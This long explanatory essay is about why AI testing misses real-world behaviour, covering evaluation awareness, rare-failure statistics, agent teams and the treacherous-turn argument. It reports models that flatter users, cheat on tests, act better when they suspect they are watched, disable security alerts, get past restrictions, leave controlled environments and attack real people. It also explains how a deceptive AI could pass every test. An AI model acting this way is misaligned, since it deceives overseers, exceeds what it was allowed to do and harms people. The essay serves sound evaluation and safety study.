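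The main problem was that AI had become too popular for a randomised study. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. If a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven, the true saving is 15%. But if the developer leaves out those three tasks, the study will find no saving.

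Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. If someone starts three agents and works on other things for two hours until they finish, dividing the time equally between the tasks would be arbitrary, and recording two hours for each would hide most of the benefit. METR now regards this kind of trial as unreliable and is looking at alternatives, such as having software analyse the transcripts of coding agents.

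Developers went from 19% slower with AI to probably faster within about a year, and better models are a likely reason. But the trials don't give a reliable figure for late 2026, because the February results come from models several generations old and from tasks that developers were still willing to do without AI. The first trial is even older, so it is often weak evidence against AI's usefulness today, just as a 2025 benchmark score would be weak evidence against its current ability.

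The trial's finding about self-reports has held up better than its main estimate. The developers were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys such as OpenAI's. They might have confused effort with time, since waiting for a model to write code can feel easier than writing it.

### When the effect depends on use

A system can also do its task very well and still change little, because its effect depends on how much people use it and what they use it for. Suppose pupils spend 200 minutes a week on maths, and an AI tutor teaches them twice as much per minute as ordinary lessons do. If they use the tutor for 10 of those minutes, they learn 5% more. If a new model teaches three times as much per minute as ordinary lessons and they still use it for 10 minutes, they learn 10% more. But if a teacher gets them to use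 the old model for an hour a week, they learn 30% more.

The effect can also be negative. If the pupils spend that hour having the tutor do their homework and learn nothing from it, they learn 30% less overall than before. A tutor that is better at homework makes this easier.

Similarly, how much a chatbot persuades people depends on how they use it. A chatbot that changed one mind in five in an open debate about tax policy might have almost no effect on people who only ask it for recipes, because the subject would hardly come up. Predicting its effect on an election would require knowing how many voters would agree to the debate, which no test of persuasive skill measures.

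## Behaviour that tests do not reveal

A model with millions of users may also do things that nobody saw it do in testing. Behaviour is unrevealed if it did not appear in a system's tests but appears in real use, or would appear in conditions that could easily arise.

Tests can miss behaviour for at least five reasons. Suppose a pharmacy chain tests an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines, finds no problems and puts the assistant on its website.

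| Why the tests missed it | What the assistant does | How to recognise this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too rare for the sample | One answer in 200,000 gives double the right dose | Many more questions of the same sort produce it, at a low and steady rate |
| A situation nobody tested | Doses are wrong whenever a customer gives a child's weight in stones | It is common as soon as somebody tests that situation |
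| Suspicion of a test | It looks up the dose if a question reads like an exam, and otherwise often guesses | Its rate changes when evaluators change only the clues that this is a test |
| An ability the test did not bring out | It orders refills without asking, but the test version could not open the ordering system | It appears when the same model gets better tools or more time |
| Many users or agents | During a shortage, it sends every customer to the same substitute, which runs out | One copy serving one customer never shows it |

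Although a fault can have several of these causes at once, they are worth separating because they need different remedies. Asking ten times as many questions would help to find the doubled dose, but it would not help to find the problem with the children's weights if all the new questions also used kilograms.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 trials and never see a certain behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 in this example. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

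If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that test result is consistent with up to 30,000 occurrences a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But the test would probably miss much rarer behaviour. If the true rate were one in a million, 10,000 trials would miss the behaviour 99% of the time, and it would still happen about 100 times a day. To lower the limit to one occurrence a day, the evaluators would need 300 million trials in which the behaviour never appeared, which is equal to three full days of real use.

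The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 trials are really 100 questions asked 100 times each, they show a lot about those questions but much less about questions in general. In the worst case, where each question either always or never produces the behaviour, they provide only as much information as 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 3 million occurrences a day.

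### Forecasting from the worst queries

A test that records only whether each answer was bad leaves out useful information about how likely a bad answer was. Two requests may both get a refusal, although one would get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to forecast failures before they happened.

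They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. For most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to each token. This let them measure very small chances without sampling millions of answers. They then turned each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heat waves, suggests that among the highest scores there is often a simple relationship:

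log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test. In n queries, the worst one should be at about the level that a share of 1/n exceeds, so setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

worst score in n queries = −(log n + b) / a

Converting the scores back into probabilities shows that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. The following example uses invented numbers and base-10 logarithms.

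| Queries | Chance that the worst query gets a bad answer | −log p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1.78 | Forecast |

In the test of 1,000 queries, the developer would almost certainly have seen no bad answers. But the worst queries were getting worse quickly enough to suggest that one of the first 100,000 users would find a query that produced a bad answer about once in 60 attempts.

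Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ones.

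The average forecast error across settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 3,000 on average. With only ten data points, a few unusual queries can change the slope of the line a lot.

The method also worked fairly well on a different problem. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in cases where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

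The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same source as queries in use, which stops being true if users start doing something new or attackers adapt to the model. Somebody must also name a behaviour before its probability can be measured, so the method does not help with behaviour that nobody has thought of. It is a real improvement on counting failures when a developer knows what to fear and has a realistic sample of requests.

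### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. It had good test results and a realistic sample of users, but the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI decided by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

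OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results generally looked good on the company's standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company also ran safety tests, mostly covering direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.

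The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company did not require a test for it before release. It gave more weight to the good figures than to the testers' vague feeling.

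The user reactions that reassured OpenAI may also have helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, which encouraged sycophancy in training and could also have made sycophantic answers look successful in the A/B test.

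This behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to notice within a weekend. Many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had seen less of it a year earlier and had not made it a priority. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who is told to quit their job may like the advice at first and feel differently days later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

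The rule of three does not hold when a test leaves out the kind of conversation in which the failures occur. Suppose 2% of conversations are about a personal decision, and a model gives harmful encouragement in 30% of those, or 0.6% of all conversations. If the model had no failures on a test of 10,000 coding and mathematics questions, the rule would give a ceiling of 0.03%, which is 20 times too low. Adding a million more such questions would lower the ceiling further and increase the error.

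Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns. Giving more weight to testers' impressions will probably help more with faults nobody has identified yet, since the testers noticed something without being told what to look for.

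Agents also meet untested situations in their work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, mentions an agent inside the company whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover notifications from a monitoring system, and disabled security alerts. Few test designers would have thought to combine an instruction about Slack messages with security alerts. Unplanned situations can also arise during the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had left their controlled environment and intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

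### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes or suspects that somebody is testing it. Researchers see it most easily when the model mentions the possibility in its reasoning, the text it writes before acting. OpenAI lists clues such as made-up data, contradictory replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. An environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can even recognize a replay of a genuine conversation as a test, because another model has to invent the tools' replies whenever the tested model does something the original model did not.

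By late 2026, it was very common for models to consider whether they were being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or conclude that it is in a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that 96% of the results are worthless. To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, researchers have to compare runs that differ in that awareness and in as little else as possible.

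That comparison is difficult because 96% of runs contain some mention of a test, so only about four in 100 would not. If the model behaved well in all four, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such runs would be 53%. Those four might also be unusual in other ways, for example because the task was very short.

In a stricter measure, Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These scores are closer to evidence of changed behaviour, but cheema objects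 that Anthropic hardly estimates how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. For example, double-checking work because of a suspected test would also count as a concrete choice.

Several experiments have now tested the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the simplest, which changes one line of the prompt. Models were given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

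peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and measured the change in only one environment. Telling a model about a test may also have a different effect from letting it guess. But a second finding points the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of such traps, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On a task from an ordinary benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated after all. peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding traps it can recognise. If so, someone who saw only the trap results would think that Anthropic had made much more progress on honesty than it had.

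Other researchers have intervened directly on models' awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that removed remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning, after which its covert misbehaviour increased. Anthropic did something similar inside an earlier Claude model by suppressing an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. According to the passage of its system card that Ivanov quotes, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing random signals had much smaller effects. The comparison was needed because interfering with a model's internals at random might also make it behave worse. Even with the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less than an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

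An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on November 3, 2026, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), every model respected them less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84% of test runs and in 5 to 24% of real ones. These results are the opposite of what the earlier findings suggest, which fit the usual worry that models behave better when they think somebody is watching.

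A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to explain part of this. It succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, so a model that expects one has a reason to ignore a note saying "do not change this folder", which looks the same whether it is a real warning or a trick.

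Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may come from harder cases in the test. Even so, the study makes it unsafe to assume that a test always overstates how well a model behaves. A developer who sees a bad result may underestimate the model's behaviour in use. The test's rates were wrong, but it was still useful because models that did better on it tended to do better in real use.

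A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lead it to do direct harm. In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI evaluation it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

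Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that everything is simulated. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly whenever it classifies a situation as simulated will sometimes misclassify a real one, and the stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. The two explanations predict the same test results and differ only in what they predict outside tests. Ordinary training probably also increases this awareness. OpenAI found that as reinforcement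 learning for capability went on, its models reasoned more about how somebody would grade or oversee them, which it calls metagaming. They did so in games as well as in safety tests.

### A model that never reached the decision

A test can also fail to reveal behaviour because the model stopped too early. Suppose an agent has to reconcile a firm's accounts and then pay the outstanding bills. In 1,000 test runs it never pays a bill without permission, but in 980 of them it runs out of budget before it reaches a payment. The test therefore contains only 20 trials of the behaviour. With no failures in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. A customer who gives the agent a larger budget may soon see unauthorised payments that the evaluators never saw.

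Evaluators can easily miss a model's ability to complete a hard task if they allow only a few attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the harder of AISI's two simulated cyberattacks in only 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail about a third of the time. AISI could observe what this model does at the end of such an attack only because some attempts got that far.

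More attempts at a test won't reveal an ability if the set-up makes success impossible. According to techUK, AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI describes scaffolding as a key factor in what the best systems can do. Users and other companies keep building better scaffolds after a model's release, so the limits found in testing can become out of date even though the model hasn't changed. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger computing budget alone can raise scores considerably.

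Much less has been published about this cause than about evaluation awareness, at least on behaviour rather than ability alone. Evaluators could, with little effort, report how many runs reached a point where the model could have misbehaved. A clean record in 1,000 runs is much stronger evidence of good behaviour if 980 of them reached that point than if only 20 did.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly give a job to several agents at once, while developers mostly test how one agent behaves with one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine on the same task. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The comparison covers five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

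In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases, because a missed case is fatal, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The two goals were deliberately incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

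Software from teams of Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software from a single agent, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

Stronger models did not make worse teams on every task. In a second task, the agents built a system that recommends news articles, and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap of the five models on the first task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's gap on the first task nor its general ability predicted its gap on the second.

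Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Each programmer had a module to finish, but none was assigned the safety of the whole system.

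Across the five models, a single agent scored on average 24 points better than a team. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for about 84% of it. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so some other difference between the runs might explain part of the result. For the news recommender, the explanation was much weaker and held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

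Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions were to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models with the sepsis software but was unreliable overall. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to make one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent with every model. The success of the safety lead is additional evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because appointing one directly changes who is responsible.

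The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it has seen the whole problem. That seems reasonable when the alternative is that patients die, but the single agent is not necessarily right, and a team that misses more cases also spends less. The researchers studied only Claude models, and only tasks in which safety and business goals cannot both be met. Teams might do no worse than single agents on tasks without that conflict. For most models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller in a third set of tasks, which involved writing proposals for consulting clients.

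Tests can also miss behaviour that arises among separate users whose agents never communicate. A navigation assistant gives good advice when it sends one driver down a side street to avoid a traffic jam, but if it sends 5,000 drivers there at the same moment, the side street becomes jammed. A test that scores each answer separately would miss this and give all 5,000 answers full marks.

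## Whether faster growth makes behaviour harder to foresee

Some people expect unrevealed behaviour to become a bigger problem as AI improves faster. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test samples a model's behaviour at one level of ability.
2. New abilities make new behaviour possible.
3. Tests at a lower level of ability do not foretell that new behaviour.
4. Faster growth leaves developers less experience of each level before the next one arrives.

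If all four are true, surprises become more likely as growth speeds up, but this could just mean that they happen more often. If every doubling of the time horizon brings one unforeseen behaviour, a doubling time of seven months leads to about 1.7 a year and a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to 3.3, even if each one is no harder to foresee than before. The stronger claim, that each surprise is harder to foresee, depends on how much developers learn between one level and the next.

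Few people dispute the premise about testing one level, since a test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. The other three premises need closer examination.

### What new abilities open up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of new ability leading to new behaviour. In mid-2026 the company let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models met a barrier in their controlled environment, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. Once, a user told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, while the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had also tried to follow the benchmark's instructions, but they gave up before they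 succeeded. OpenAI's existing tests had missed failures of this kind.

A model that can do something won't necessarily do it, and a more capable model may behave better because it understands what people want. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside its permitted environment in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a similar result from the security company Gray Swan, which gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Models from five other developers had rates of at least 10%.

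A prediction that Mythos 5's successor would have the same rate would have been too pessimistic by a factor of about 13. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising tests, but if it is mostly real, it shows that danger and unpredictability are separate problems.

A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned with their developers' intentions as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often per job but people give it twenty times as many jobs, the number of incidents doubles.

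### The tiger cub and the treacherous turn

Parents of a gentle ten-year-old usually expect the child to become a gentle adult, because they have watched the child's character in gradually more serious situations and know how other people's children turned out. Two well-known images of AI give different reasons to doubt a similar expectation about its behaviour.

In an interview with CBS News, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compared humanity to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub". He said the owner should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported the remark on April 28, 2025.

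The tiger cub analogy adds to the growing child analogy the idea that something can be harmless because it is weak. A cub that pounces on its owner's ankle does little damage, but the same pounce from an adult tiger could kill. The cub hides nothing, so its owner could foresee the danger by watching what it tries to do instead of how much harm it causes. For AI, this means recording failed attempts at bad behaviour as carefully as successful ones. The analogy is imperfect because people know what adult tigers are like, but nobody has seen a fully grown AI. Developers can also change a model's training, while a tiger's owner has much less influence over its instincts.

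The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a worse possibility, the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI has goals that its makers would reject, but it behaves well while it is weak because they would otherwise shut it down or change it. As it gets cleverer, it behaves even better because it knows more about what they want to see. Once they can no longer stop it, it pursues its own goals.

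In this scenario, a treacherous AI behaves well as a strategy, so it would pass every test, as an honest one would. A clean record therefore provides no reassurance. A tester who initially thought there was a 5% chance of treachery should still think so after a million passes. Watching a tiger cub for longer does help, because its attempts to do harm are visible.

A treacherous turn requires an AI to have lasting goals of its own, to recognise when it is safe to act on them, and never to give itself away before then. Critics reply that an AI would probably try to deceive people before it was good at it. If it gave itself away in 1% of tests, a thousand tests would almost certainly catch it. This is a good reply as long as developers treat a slip as a warning. If they only train the model not to repeat it, the model may learn to conceal its goals better. Faster growth would also shorten the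 period in which the model tried to deceive people but was still bad enough at it to be caught.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current models pursue something like the appearance of success, mostly through a jumble of habits that did well in training. It treats this as a sign of serious problems, though not as intentional sabotage. OpenAI also observes that more capable models appear to be more aware of their own situation, which is one ingredient of a treacherous turn.

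### Do abilities arrive without warning?

If abilities appeared suddenly, tests on weaker models would give no warning of the behaviour those abilities allow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers).

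Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring produced many of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same kind of model improved smoothly with size.

Long jobs work like a test without partial credit since, if the steps are independent, their chances of success multiply along the chain.

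| Success at each step | 20-step job | 500-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% |

As success per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, agents go from nearly useless to fairly useful for 500-step jobs. That change is real for the people who assign the jobs, even though a researcher who measures errors per step would see a steady fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and could forecast it. Schaeffer and colleagues' point therefore helps forecasters who know which smooth quantity to follow and how many steps the job has.

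The same arithmetic can make behaviour seem to appear suddenly, as with the bill-paying agent that seldom got as far as a payment. Suppose that after finishing a 500-step job, an agent makes a payment without permission one time in five. A model with 99% success per step would do so about once in 1,000 test runs, and a model with 99.9% about 121 times. Testers could have found the tendency in the weaker model by starting some runs at step 490, since about 90% of those would reach the end.

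Scoring doesn't explain every jump. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* describes simulated humanoid figures that learned to reach a goal by trial and error. With a network of 4 layers, the figure threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 it vaulted over walls. Performance jumped once the network passed a critical depth. No one could have foreseen the vaulting, even from a smooth chart of distance to the goal. These agents are very different from language models, but they illustrate how a forecaster might predict a system's performance without predicting its method.

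Later work has made some gains in skill more predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters followed an almost straight line during reinforcement learning. Extending that line from early checkpoints sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the final reasoning ability. The method predicts skill within one training run, but not what a model will do with that skill.

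### The life of a test

The premise about faster growth is easiest to assess with numbers. A test of long tasks saturates when models can complete the hardest ones, so its useful life is roughly:

life = doubling time × log₂(length of the hardest tasks / current time horizon)

If a test's hardest tasks are four times as long as today's horizon, the test stays useful for two doublings. That is 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 7.2 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. A team that needs six months to build the test would get eight months of use from it at the slower pace and about five weeks at the faster one.

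The team could set longer tasks, but to last 14 months at the faster pace, the hardest would have to be about 15 times as long as the current horizon. For a model with a horizon of 27 hours, that means tasks of about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work by a skilled person. Somebody would have to write those tasks and check that they could be done.

Some tests of behaviour, such as whether a model flatters people who ask for advice, can stay useful however long the model's time horizon becomes. But a test in which the model always gives up at an obstacle is out of date as soon as a model can get past it. The idea that faster growth makes behaviour harder to foresee is therefore most convincing for behaviour that depends on long, independent work.

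Experience with a model can also be measured in conversations instead of months. If a model is in service for half as long but twice as many people use it, the developer sees the same number of conversations, which is just as useful for finding rare faults. But having more users doesn't reveal slow effects any sooner. It still takes a year to find out whether taking a chatbot's advice for a year makes people worse at deciding for themselves.

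### Fixed models and frequent releases

A released model's parameters stay fixed, so evidence about it accumulates until the developer replaces it. But its tools, instructions and uses change, and its behaviour can change with them.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured rates of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so users' requests were not the only cause. For the kinds of misbehaviour that varied most, the change of model mattered more.

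Frequent releases can make each step small, even when growth is fast. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year and a developer releases a model every month, each model's horizon is about 1.2 times its predecessor's. If the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year and the developer releases two models a year, each step is about 1.8 times. A fast-growing series can therefore have smaller steps than a slow one, so that each version is tested at nearly the same level of ability as the next. This seems the best objection to the argument that faster growth makes behaviour harder to foresee. The objection is weaker when a company leaves several internal versions unreleased between public ones, because outsiders then see a larger step.

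A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its ability changes little. In April 2025, a routine update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses two experiments in which researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour without making it much more capable. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft and violence as ways to make money. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst practice environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. That model cheated a lot, but on other matters it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, unless the prompt mentioned grading and the model could see a grader.

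Both experiments rewarded a narrow kind of bad behaviour, which spread widely in one and stayed mostly within graded tasks in the other. So developers who don't understand how the effects of training spread can be surprised at any speed of growth. Faster growth makes behaviour harder to foresee mainly if it brings more changes to training and leaves less time to study each one.

### Traits that follow a trend in training

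If behaviour changes steadily during training, developers may be able to foresee it. One trait researchers have followed is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it thinks its grader will reward. The grader is the program or model that scores its attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and the users preferred double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If both copies follow the grader's stated preference, the model is seeking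 reward, because the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether the code works.

The team tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

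The same method also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The effect of the model's belief about what the grader rewarded had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

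This is good evidence that an unwanted trait can grow measurably during training, although the coding results rose clearly on only two of the four main tests and were mixed on the others. It is weaker evidence that such traits are predictable, because the researchers did not use early checkpoints to forecast later ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result by comparing versions of an open model, Olmo 3, from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the trend may not be general.

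A theory of why traits spread would be more useful than a trend line. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, applies to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form:

change in the trait's share = covariance(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and w is the factor by which training raises the weight of that answer. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have a higher w.

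Suppose 20% of a model's answers are bluffs, and each training step doubles the weight of answers that pass a check. If 60% of the bluffs pass but only 30% of the other answers do, w averages 1.6 for bluffs and 1.3 for the rest. The formula then gives a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of bluffs, to 23.5%, though nobody set out to reward bluffing. If the pass rates stayed the same, the share would be about 67% after ten steps.

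Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models. But in practice pass rates don't stay the same for long, so the equation is more reliable for predicting the next stretch of training than for predicting next year's model. It also works only if the developer is already measuring the trait.

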